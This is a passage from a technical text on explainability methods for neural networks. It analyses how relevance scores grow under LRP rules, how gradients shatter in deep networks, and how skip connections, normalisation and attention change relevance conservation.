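The last step divides top and bottom by $p$, with $c = |n|/p$ as before. The expression increases with $c$, so the neuron with the largest cancellation ratio sets the norm of its layer whatever the value of γ. Writing each layer's factor as a single fraction and multiplying over the layers gives the bound for the whole network:

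$$\frac{\lVert R_{\text{input}}\rVert_1}{\lVert R_{\text{output}}\rVert_1} \le \prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1 + \gamma + c_l}{1 + \gamma - c_l}$$

Here $c_l$ is the largest ratio in layer $l$. For 16 layers with $c_l = 0.5$, the bound at γ = 0 is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. At γ = 1, each factor falls from 3 to 5/3 and the bound to about 3,500. The table gives the 16-layer bound for other values.

| γ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.9$ | $c = 0.99$ |
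|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.04 | 19 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3,500 | 5.4 million | 35 million |
| 10 | 4.3 | 14 | 18 |

A positive γ helps most where cancellation is severe. As $c$ approaches 1, the factor for LRP-0 grows without limit, but the factor for LRP-γ never exceeds $1 + 2/\gamma$. With γ = 1, no layer can more than triple the absolute relevance. In the two-layer network, which also reaches this bound, γ = 1 reduces the scores from 181 and −180 to about 4 and −3.

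The row for γ = 0.04 shows that the bound alone is not enough to choose γ. This setting gave the best combination of stability and target sensitivity in the experiments of Maess and colleagues, but with $c = 0.5$ it only halves the bound, which remains in the tens of millions. Either the actual cancellation ratios were much closer to 1, where a small γ has more effect, or the heatmaps were far from the worst case, or both.

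The proof covers only neurons whose positive contributions outweigh their negative ones. In a network without biases this includes every active hidden neuron, but a positive bias can keep a neuron active even when its negative contributions are larger. Suppose the contributions are +10 and −15 and the bias is 6, so the output is 1. The denominator in the formula for the shares excludes the bias, so it is −5 at γ = 0 and zero at γ = 0.5. The amplification factor is 5 at γ = 0, becomes infinite at γ = 0.5 and falls to 7 at γ = 1. For such a neuron, a moderate increase in γ makes the growth worse.

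### Bounds that do not contain the weights

Binder and colleagues analyse LRP-αβ with α = 1 + β, which they call LRP-β. A neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes $1 + \beta$ times its relevance to the positive ones and $-\beta$ times to the negative ones, so its amplification factor is $1 + 2\beta$. This factor does not depend on the weights, which only determine how each part is divided up.

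Their first bound concerns singular values. For a layer with $R$ output neurons it is

$$\sigma_1 \le \sqrt{R}\,\sqrt{(1+\beta)^2 + \beta^2} \le \sqrt{R}\,(1 + \sqrt{2}\,\beta)$$

With β = 0, a single layer can reach its bound of $\sqrt{R}$ if all its neurons pass their whole relevance to the same input. Multiplying the bounds for $n$ layers gives $(1+\sqrt{2}\beta)^n \prod_l \sqrt{R_l}$, which is enormous even when relevance does not grow. For 16 layers with 1,000 outputs each and β = 0, it is 10²⁴. But in that case each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with non-negative entries and columns that sum to 1, and a product of such matrices is another of the same kind. The one-layer bound therefore applies to the whole network and gives $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. The product of the bounds is far larger because it treats the layers separately. Binder and colleagues recognise that the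 layer widths make the product bound less useful, and go on to bound the scores themselves.

That second bound starts with a total relevance of 1 at the output. After $n$ layers, each input feature's score lies in a range of width

$$r = 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}\quad\text{for } \beta > 0, \qquad r = 1\quad\text{for } \beta = 0$$

The L1 norm gives a smaller range with less work. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive relevances in a layer and $N$ the size of the negative sum. No single score can lie outside the range from $-N$ to $P$, whose width $P + N$ is the absolute relevance. Each layer multiplies this by at most $1 + 2\beta$, so the width after $n$ layers is at most $(1+2\beta)^n$. For 16 layers the two results compare as follows:

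| β | Range from Binder and colleagues | $(1+2\beta)^{16}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 39,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 164,000 | 18 |
| 1 | 3.2 billion | 43 million |

The published range jumps from 1 to more than 32,000 as soon as β rises above zero, although the rule changes only slightly. The jump comes from a step in the proof that replaces β² with (1 + β)², which doubles the growth per layer when β is small.

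Even the smaller range grows exponentially for any fixed β above zero. With β = 1 it triples per layer, as fast as the LRP-0 bound grows when the cancellation ratio is 0.5. A range of 43 million is too large to give a practical guarantee for the averaging problem. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ heatmaps to reach a precision that takes 185 heatmaps when the range is 1.

Relevance can also grow under LRP-β. With β = 1, the two-layer network above has scores of 5 and −4, so its absolute relevance is 9, or 3². That is far less than the 361 of LRP-0, but it does not shrink when the cancellation does. If every 9 in the network is replaced with 0.001, the output at (1, 1) becomes about 99.98. LRP-0 then gives scores of about 100 and −0.02, which match the effect of setting $x_2$ to zero, since that raises the output by 0.02. LRP-β with β = 1 gives about 500 and −400. This rule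 amplifies less than LRP-0 where the cancellation ratio is above 0.5, and more where it is below.

Binder and colleagues set their range against a corresponding bound for gradients, which for ReLU networks is twice the product of the layers' weight norms:

$$r = 2\,\lVert W_n\rVert_2\,\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_1\rVert_2$$

Doubling all the weights in a 16-layer network multiplies this by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and leaves the range for LRP-β unchanged. The comparison somewhat favors LRP-β, because its range describes shares of an output set to 1, while the gradient is that of the logit. Without biases, doubling the weights also multiplies the logit by 65,536, along with every LRP heatmap that starts from the logit. The shares under LRP-0 don't change either, since the common factor cancels when each neuron's contributions are divided by their sum. LRP-β differs in that its bound does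 not depend on the relative sizes of the weights, and so does not depend on how closely the contributions cancel.

With β = 0 the absolute relevance cannot grow, but heatmaps can still lose their target sensitivity in a deep network, because a long product of non-negative matrices can approach a matrix of rank one. Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions. Heatmaps can also lose target sensitivity when the relevance grows. In the two-layer network with β = 1, the lower layer triples the (1, −1) part of the relevance and leaves the (1, 1) part unchanged, so in a deep stack of such layers almost every starting relevance ends up as a huge multiple of (1, −1). In the experiments of Sixt and colleagues, heatmaps under the common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged.

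### How much a product of layer bounds overstates

Growth reaches a layer-by-layer bound only if the relevance sits on the most amplifying neurons of every layer and opposing relevances never meet again at the same neuron. Networks with random weights are a useful test of how often these conditions hold, because one can calculate the true growth and compare it with the bound.

The same problem occurs in the forward direction in certified training, which produces networks with provable limits on how far small input changes can move the output. Interval bound propagation starts with an interval for each input feature and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. In effect, it replaces the weights with their absolute values, so opposing paths from the same feature add up when they should cancel. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that under Xavier initialisation,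 a common way to choose random starting weights, a layer with $n$ inputs multiplies the average interval width by $\tfrac14\sqrt{n}$. For the largest layer in its experiments, with 32,768 inputs, the factor is about 45.

The true widths are much smaller than the computed ones. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the two for linear networks with random weights. With two layers and 500 neurons between them, the true width is about 0.056 times the computed one. This is because the size of a sum of $n$ terms with random signs is typically proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum of their absolute values is proportional to $n$. For normally distributed weights, the ratio is about $1.25/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. Every two further layers of this width multiply it by 0.056 or less, so at 16 layers the true width is at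 most about one ten-billionth of the computed one.

For gradients of random ReLU networks, the discrepancy is just as large. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study the Lipschitz constant, which is the network's steepest slope anywhere in its input space. Their random weights are scaled so that each layer preserves the length of its input on average. A wide square layer of such weights can still stretch one particular direction by a factor of about 2.8, and the product over 16 layers is about 17 million. Earlier upper bounds for deep networks of this kind also grew exponentially with depth. Dirksen and colleagues prove that without biases the constant grows only as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $e$ is about 2.718. Going from 1 to 16 hidden layers therefore increases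 it by a factor of about 2, up to constants that do not depend on depth. With biases drawn from a fixed, well-behaved distribution, their upper bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$.

This result also gives an estimate for relevance. If all $d$ input features equal 1, the absolute relevance under gradient × input is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is at most of the order of $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. The logit's magnitude is typically of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. The absolute relevance therefore exceeds the logit by a factor of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, and depth adds very little. Multiplying the amplification factors of single neurons gives a far larger estimate. In a random layer of 1,000 neurons, the contributions to a typical active neuron cancel so closely that its amplification factor is around 20, and multiplying 16 such factors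 gives nearly 10²¹. Almost all of this growth disappears when opposing relevances recombine.

This may not carry over to real networks, for two reasons. First, the theorem requires layers wider than the number of input features times the sixth power of the depth, and no practical 16-layer image network comes close to that width. Chance has a larger effect in narrower networks. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that, as depth and width grow together, the logarithm of a fixed vector's length after multiplication by all the matrices approaches a normal distribution. The length itself therefore varies by multiplicative factors, and some random networks stretch the vector far more than the median network does. Second, training makes the weights depend on one another, and these results don't rule out that training produces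 the kind of alignment built into the two-layer example.

### Growth in trained networks

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, provide a direct look at how much cancels inside a trained network. They split a ReLU network $f$ into two networks with only non-negative weights, $g$ and $h$, such that $f = g - h$. Mathematicians call this a difference-of-convex, or DC, decomposition. Each neuron gets two activations, one for each network. If $z^+$ collects everything that raises the neuron's sum and $z^-$ everything that lowers it, the identity

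$$\max(0,\,z^+ - z^-) = \max(z^+, z^-) - z^-$$

makes it possible to pass $\max(z^+, z^-)$ up through one network and $z^-$ through the other. The subtraction inside the neuron never takes place.

In the two-layer example at (1, 1), each hidden neuron has $z^+ = 10$ and $z^- = 9$. At the output, $g$ is 10 × 10 + 9 × 9 = 181 and $h$ is 9 × 10 + 10 × 9 = 180, which are the sizes of the two LRP-0 scores. The forward pass of the split network keeps apart the same two quantities that the backward pass of LRP-0 produces in the original network.

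Zimmermann and Loho applied the decomposition to VGG16. Without stabilisation, activations in the late layers reached the order of 10¹⁸ and numerical errors the order of 10⁹, even though the program corrected the activations after every layer to keep their difference equal to the original activation. The errors were only about one part in a billion, but they were many orders of magnitude larger than that difference, which is the size of an ordinary activation. When they ran LRP on the unstabilised split network, the heatmaps were almost entirely white, with a few meaningless specks. To stabilise the forward pass, they divide all the activations in a layer by 10 whenever any of them exceeds 10.

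If the growth of 10¹⁸ were spread evenly over VGG16's 16 layers of weights, each layer would contribute a factor of about 13. An LRP-0 neuron reaches that factor at a cancellation ratio of about 0.86. Random signs would produce similar growth, since multiplying the interval factor $\tfrac14\sqrt{n}$ over the layers of VGG16 gives about 10¹⁷. The comparison is rough because trained weights are not random and the two calculations treat inactive neurons differently, but it suggests that the blow-up does not require special alignment of the weights.

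The figure of 10¹⁸ is only an upper bound on relevance. The split network adds up all paths without cancellation, whereas LRP-0 lets opposing paths from the same pixel cancel. The split network also includes paths through neurons that are inactive in the original network. For example, a neuron with contributions of +9 and −10 outputs zero and passes on no relevance under LRP-0, but both halves of the split network carry a value of 10 for it. The absolute relevance of the original VGG16 could therefore be many orders of magnitude smaller, as it is in random networks.

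Indirect evidence suggests that trained networks stay far below the bound for LRP-β. In the averaging experiments of Binder and colleagues, the averages for β = 1 varied only about 3 to 7 times as much as those for β = 0, depending on the network. One of the three networks was ResNet-50, where tripling at each of the 50 layers would allow a factor of about 7 × 10²³. The variation of an average is not the same as the largest possible score, but a gap of more than twenty orders of magnitude leaves little doubt that most of the growth the bound permits did not occur.

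## Why do gradients of deep networks grow and change sign over short distances?

The gradients of a deep network explode when their size grows with the depth of the network. They shatter when the gradients at nearby inputs become less alike as the network gets deeper. People often confuse these two problems. Both also affect LRP-0 in ReLU networks, since it gives the same scores as gradient × input.

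Gradients can explode without shattering, or the reverse. Ten linear neurons in a chain, each with a weight of 2, multiply their input by 1,024. The gradient is large but the same at every input, so it has exploded without shattering. A function whose slope switches between +1 and −1 every thousandth of a unit has a small gradient, but its gradient at one point is no guide to the gradient a short distance away.

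### A small network with both problems

The tent map is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, composed it with itself many times to prove that some deep networks compute functions that much shallower ones cannot approximate unless they are exponentially large. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds it from two ReLU units:

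$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac12\right)$$

Below ½, only the first unit is active, so the slope is 2. Above ½, both are active, so the slope is 2 − 4 = −2.

The output lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of the map. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ covers the whole interval and the second copy traces a complete tent. It traces another as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces and halves their width. By the chain rule, the slope after $L$ copies is a product of $L$ factors of 2 or −2, so its size is $2^L$. The slope is negative if an odd number of copies receive an input above ½.

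With $L = 10$, the network has 20 ReLU units and 1,024 pieces. Each piece is slightly less than 0.001 wide, and the slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units for that many pieces, because each unit adds only one breakpoint.

At $x = 0.3$ the ten-layer network outputs 0.8, and gradient × input gives $x$ a score of −307.2. At $x \approx 0.2996$ the output is also 0.8, but the score is +306.8. A heatmap would show the feature in deep blue for the first input and deep red for the second, although the inputs differ by only about 0.0004.

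The score at 0.3 differs from the output by 308, which is the contribution of the biases. Replacing the constant ½ in every layer with $u/2$ restores conservation, where $u$ is a second input that equals 1 and that every layer passes on unchanged. The scores are then −307.2 for $x$ and +308 for $u$. They sum to the output, 0.8, but their absolute values sum to 769 times the output.

This network is fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of the pieces disappeared. The doubling requires each tent to fill the range that the next layer folds. If noise lowers a peak below ½, for example, the next layer no longer folds that tent.

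### Random networks can shatter without exploding

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, looked for the same behaviour in networks with random weights. Their simplest networks took one number and returned one number, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like the position of a particle in Brownian motion. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours. A 50-layer residual network, where skip connections add each block's input to its output, fell in between.

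Their explanation uses the path formula for the gradient, in which every path of active neurons contributes the product of its weights. The random weights are independent and average zero, so two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through the paths that are active at both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the $N$ neurons in a layer are active at each input and a quarter at both, as if coin flips decided which neurons were active. They give the weights a variance of $2/N$, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient and the covariance between the two gradients by

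$$\frac N2 \cdot \frac 2N = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac N4 \cdot \frac 2N = \frac12$$

After $L$ layers the gradient has kept its typical size, but the correlation has fallen to $1/2^L$.

In a residual network without normalisation, the skip connection adds 1 to the factors by which each layer multiplies the variance and covariance of the gradients. The variance doubles in each layer and the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2, so the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$. These gradients both explode and shatter, though they shatter more slowly than in a plain network.

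| Layers | Correlation, plain | Correlation, residual | Typical gradient size, residual (plain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 32 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 4,096 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 million |

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of inputs, considerably changes the result for residual networks. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, where β is a factor that scales down what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1, and of 0.1 when β is 1.

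### How near is nearby?

The formula $1/2^L$ does not depend on the distance between the two inputs. It describes a typical pair, where many neurons are active at only one of the inputs, so it does not apply to a photograph and a slightly altered copy. If a share $q$ of the neurons in each layer is active at both inputs, the same argument multiplies the correlation by $2q$ per layer. For $q = 0.45$ this factor is 0.9, and the correlation after 20 layers is 0.12 instead of one millionth. The correlation still falls exponentially, but the rate depends on how far apart the inputs are. The evidence about nearby inputs comes from the plots of the one-dimensional networks, and the 24-layer network in those plots had an extra step that centred each neuron's values around zero.

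That step matters because the coin-flip assumption often fails without this kind of normalisation. Balduzzi and colleagues measured plain networks without batch normalisation and found that the share of neurons active at both inputs rose with depth. By layer 50, nearly every neuron was either always on or always off. Such a network is close to linear, so its gradients should shatter much less than the theorem predicts.

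Counting breakpoints leads to a similar conclusion. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in random networks the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, far below the exponential maximum that the tent map reaches. Their experiments found roughly one piece per neuron. At that rate, the 4,800 hidden neurons of the 24-layer network would put about 19 breakpoints between neighbouring grid points, if all the breakpoints fell evenly within the grid. With about 100 active neurons per layer, switching one off removes only about 1% of the active paths. Neighbouring gradients would therefore keep a correlation of about 0.9, whereas white noise would have none. This rough estimate suggests that the networks Balduzzi and colleagues plotted were far more jagged than the ones Hanin and Rolnick studied.

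### What happens after training?

Balduzzi and colleagues analyse only networks at initialisation and expect shattering to decrease during training. Their training runs also suggest that the networks for which the theorem predicts the worst shattering are hard to train, so few people will need heatmaps for them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain ReLU network with 198 layers did worse than a linear model, which reached 40% accuracy. A network of the same kind whose initial weights made it behave linearly, so that its gradients did not shatter at the start, did about as well as a residual network.

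Hanin and Rolnick followed small fully connected networks through training on handwritten digits, up to test accuracies of 95–98%. The number of pieces along a line fell slightly at first and then recovered, and it always stayed close to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds far fewer regions than the maximum even in networks trained to memorise their data. The exponential folding of the tent map is thus possible but not typical. The regions are still small. In a network with $n$ neurons, the nearest border was usually between $0.4/n$ and $1.5/n$ from an input, so the gradient jumps after a very short distance. A single jump usually changes only the paths through one neuron, however.

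Gradients grow during training. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the largest gradient over the training data grew 63-fold in a network with 256 hidden neurons and 40-fold in one with 65,536. For ResNet-50, a residual image network, the product of the layers' separate limits was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gradient they observed. To check whether they had missed steeper places between the training images, they took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients in a smaller network, ResNet-18, and blended them with one another. The gradients at the blends were less than twice as large. This is good evidence against extremely large gradients near the data, but it does not show whether neighbouring gradients point the same way.

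The evidence from trained networks consists mostly of illustrations. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did. Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten 2 across the input of a trained convolutional network and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The output varied little, but the gradient × input scores varied strongly. Both examples show gradients that are less stable than the output, but neither compares networks of different depths.

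In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) varied the depth of trained networks and found that it had little effect on how grainy the gradient maps were. However, their measure compares neighbouring pixels within one map, while shattering concerns the same pixel at neighbouring inputs. A linear classifier with random weights shows the difference, because its gradient map looks like television static but is identical for every image. The study therefore does not refute shattering, but it is a reason not to take a grainy map as proof of it. The sharp corner in ReLU appears to be a cause of the graininess, since training with a smoothed version of the function roughly halved the study's measure.

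Sarpong and Commey describe shattering as a known property of deep networks that grows with depth, and Maess and colleagues give it as a reason why gradient × input is noisy. The growth with depth is well supported for random networks that meet the coin-flip assumption. In trained networks, it is plausible that shattering makes gradient × input noisy, but none of the measurements above establishes that the correlation halves with every layer, or that it falls at some other rate.

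### Why the predictions can still be good

A function whose values stay within a range of width $A$ cannot keep a slope of size $s$ for a distance greater than $A/s$, because it would leave the range. For a range of 1 and a slope of 1,024, the limit is 1/1,024, which is the width of each piece of the ten-layer tent map. Gradients can therefore explode even when outputs are bounded, but a large gradient must shrink or change sign within a short distance.

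Bounding the activations inside the network does not prevent this growth either. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with batch normalisation in every layer and weights that preserve length. All the activations stay bounded, but for some choices of weights the network's greatest sensitivity to its input grows exponentially with depth. The proof uses specially chosen weights and inputs, so it does not show that such growth is typical.

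High accuracy constrains the gradient just as little. Suppose a classifier chooses one class when its logit is positive and the other when it is negative, and the logit is

$$f(x) = 4x - 2 + 0.01\,T^{(10)}(x)$$

where $T^{(10)}$ is the ten-layer tent map. The last term never adds more than 0.01, so it can change the decision only for $x$ between 0.4975 and 0.5, which is a quarter of one percent of the inputs. But it changes the slope from 4 to either 14.24 or −6.24, and the slope has the wrong sign on half of the interval. With 20 tent layers the slopes would be in the tens of thousands, with the same limit on changed decisions. Ordinary training penalises wrong outputs at the training inputs and puts no direct penalty on such a ripple. (Averaging the slope over a few pieces would bring it back close to 4, which is the idea behind several remedies.) In real networks, *Characterizing Model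 Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) finds that ImageNet classifiers without special training for robustness have gradients that look like noise and bear little resemblance to the image.

### What this does to gradient × input and LRP-0

Multiplying a shattered gradient by the input does not stabilize it. The input features hardly change between nearby inputs, so when a feature's gradient changes sign, its score does too. The same happens with LRP-0.

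Conservation does little to keep the scores stable. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores add up to the logit, so their total is stable if the logit is. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 scores, and they can change in any way that keeps the same sum. Such a network is also linear along the line from the zero input to the image, so brightening the whole image by a constant factor doesn't change the gradient. Any other change to the image, such as shifting it by a pixel, may change the gradient.

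Explosion and shattering affect a heatmap differently. Multiplying every slope by a thousand does not change the picture if the plotting software scales the colours to the largest score, as it usually does. Shattering changes the pattern from one input to the next, even if no score is large.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes in the gradient as often meaningless artefacts of the piecewise-linear network. In the tent map, though, the slope of −1,024 at $x = 0.3$ is correct, and raising $x$ by 0.0001 lowers the output by about 0.1. It is a mistake to read the score of −307.2 as the effect of the whole feature, because that reading predicts that setting $x$ to zero would raise the output by 307, when it actually lowers it by 0.8.

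## What do skip connections, normalisation and attention do to relevance?

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 and gradient × input give the same scores, which add up to the logit. Most current image and language models also contain skip connections, normalisation layers or attention. A skip connection only adds activations, so the ordinary rules still work. The normalisation in language models divides activations by their own spread, and attention multiplies activations by one another, so gradient × input no longer conserves relevance through these layers, even without biases.

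### Skip connections

Where a skip connection rejoins the network, let $h_s$ be the activation it carries and $h_m$ the one from the block's layers. LRP-0 splits the relevance $R$ of their sum as at any other neuron:

$$R_s = \frac{h_s}{h_s + h_m}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{h_m}{h_s + h_m}\,R$$

If $h_s = 10$ and $h_m = -9$, the branches nearly cancel, and a relevance of 1 splits into +10 and −9. The skip connection usually copies the block's input, so both branches lead back to the same neurons, and much of this growth may disappear when the opposing relevances recombine there.

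Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose a split that cannot grow. It uses the sizes of the two activations and ignores their signs:

$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\,R$$

The example now gives 0.53 and 0.47. Bach and colleagues gave dividing relevance without regard to sign as an example of a bad rule. It does little extra harm here, because the method already ignores negative weights in the other layers and so could not show opposing evidence.

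Otsuki and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They added pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, then subtracted the area they got by deleting pixels in the same order. Their method scored 54.5%. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, scored 37.1%. Their version of the original LRP scored 1.1%, and integrated gradients scored −1.1%. They did not test gradient × input.

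The splitting rule explains only a small part of this result, since dividing the relevance equally between the branches still gave 51.7%. A final step that rounds the heatmap to eight levels had a larger effect, raising one variant from 37.6%, about the level of Grad-CAM, to 51.0%. Rounding adds no information about which pixels matter more, and the score depends only on the order of the pixels, so this gain must come from how the test orders tied pixels.

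### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation sits between a linear layer and its ReLU. In a trained network, its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are fixed numbers, as are a learned scale $s$ and shift $t$:

$$y = s\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t$$

This is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, so one can merge it into the layer below without changing the function the network computes. The weights become $ws/\sigma$ and the bias becomes $s(b - \mu)/\sigma + t$. LRP implementations commonly do this before they propagate relevance.

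Merging makes no difference to LRP-0 if the program also applies LRP-0 to the normalisation step, because the result is gradient × input either way. Merging does change the result for shortcuts and for rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently. Otsuki and colleagues, for example, use a shortcut that passes relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. Combined with LRP-0 in the layer below, this brings back the small denominator. Suppose contributions of +1.00 and −0.99 give $z = 0.01$, and that $\mu = -0.99$, $\sigma = s = 1$ and $t = 0$, so that $y = 1$. If the neuron's relevance is 1, the shortcut passes all of it to $z$, and dividing by 0.01 gives the inputs 100 and −99. After merging, they receive 1.00 and −0.99, and the merged bias receives the remaining 0.99.

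Otsuki and colleagues avoid this blow-up because their denominators contain only positive weights. But if $s$ is negative, the inputs with positive weights lower $y$, and without merging they get all the relevance. After merging, the sign of each weight shows whether its input raises or lowers the value that enters the ReLU.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) does the opposite of merging. It defines LRP rules for elementary tensor operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a new type of layer built from known operations needs no new rule. As the example above shows, when an operation subtracts a constant, such a scheme must assign the constant its own share of the relevance.

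### LayerNorm and the collapse of the total

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of activations. LayerNorm normalises each token's vector by that vector's own mean $m$ and variance $V$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{\epsilon + V}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε in LRP-ε. The scale depends on the input, unlike in batch normalisation.

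Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that gradient × input loses almost all the signed relevance at this layer. A short way to see it is to multiply every $x_i$ by a number $t$. By the chain rule, the gradient × input scores of the $x_i$ add up to the rate at which $f$ changes with $t$ at $t = 1$. The outputs of the layer become

$$y_i(t) = \frac{t\,(x_i - m)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + t^2 V}}, \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt}\Big|_{t=1} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + V}\;y_i$$

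and multiplying by the slope of $f$ with respect to each $y_i$ and adding up gives their result:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + V}\sum_i R(y_i) = \left(1 - \frac{V}{\epsilon + V}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With $V = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the total remains, because doubling a token's vector leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged and the function is therefore almost flat in that direction. LayerNorm works on one token at a time, so the total that shrinks is the token's own, which is the number a heatmap of words displays. Skip connections that bypass the layer can still bring the token some relevance.

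Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon + V}$ as a constant when they compute the explanation. They run ordinary gradient × input but let no gradient flow through that factor. This method handles skip connections automatically, because the gradient of a sum gives the LRP-0 split. Otsuki and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that Ali and colleagues ignored skip connections.

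As a small example, let $f = 3y_1 + y_2 - 2y_3 - 2y_4$ and $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, with a negligible $\epsilon$. The mean of $x$ is 0 and its variance is 1, so $y = x$ and $f = 8$.

| Feature | Value | Gradient × input | Scale treated as constant | Drop in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.97 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.44 |
| $x_3$ | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 |
| $x_4$ | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 |
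| Sum | 0 | 0 | 8 | |

Gradient × input reduces the signed total from 8 to 0 and the absolute relevance from 8 to 2. Dividing by the spread can at most double the absolute relevance, so it is not a source of explosive growth. Subtracting the mean can cause such growth, because it is an ordinary sum in which large contributions may cancel. If every $x_i$ is 1,000 higher, the output is still 8, but with the scale treated as constant the scores become 3,003, 1,001, −1,998 and −1,998. RMSNorm, a variant used in the Llama language models, avoids this by not subtracting the mean.

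The last column shows a drawback of the repair. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output, because it lowers the variance and so enlarges the other normalised values. The repaired rule gives this feature the wrong sign, while gradient × input gets it right. Treating the scale as constant restores the total but ignores a real effect, so the repair needs experimental support.

Those experiments favour the LayerNorm repair. Ali and colleagues started from a blank input, added words (or image patches, or parts of a molecule) from the most relevant down, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The repair improved this score on all nine datasets, including SST-2, a set of film reviews, where it scored 0.907 and gradient × input scored 0.847. For two transformers, they also compared the sum of the relevance scores with the model's output. The sum followed the output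 closely with the repair but not with gradient × input, whose sum was almost anticorrelated with the output for a classifier of handwritten digits.

### Attention: products

An attention head lets each token collect information from others. For token $j$ it computes a matching score $q_{ij}$ with every token $i$, converts these scores into weights $p_{ij}$ with the softmax function, and returns a weighted average:

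$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{q_{kj}}}$$

(A linear layer normally transforms the $x_i$ first, and the results are called values.) The weights, like the $x_i$, depend on the input, so the head multiplies activations by activations.

Gradient × input counts such a product twice. For $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the slopes are 3 and 2, so each factor gets a score of 6 and the total is 12, twice the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) show in *AttnLRP* that with $N$ factors the total is $N$ times the output. If ten layers in a row each square their input, the total is 1,024 times the output. The signed total itself grows, even when there are no positive and negative scores to cancel.

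For a whole attention head, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\,x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

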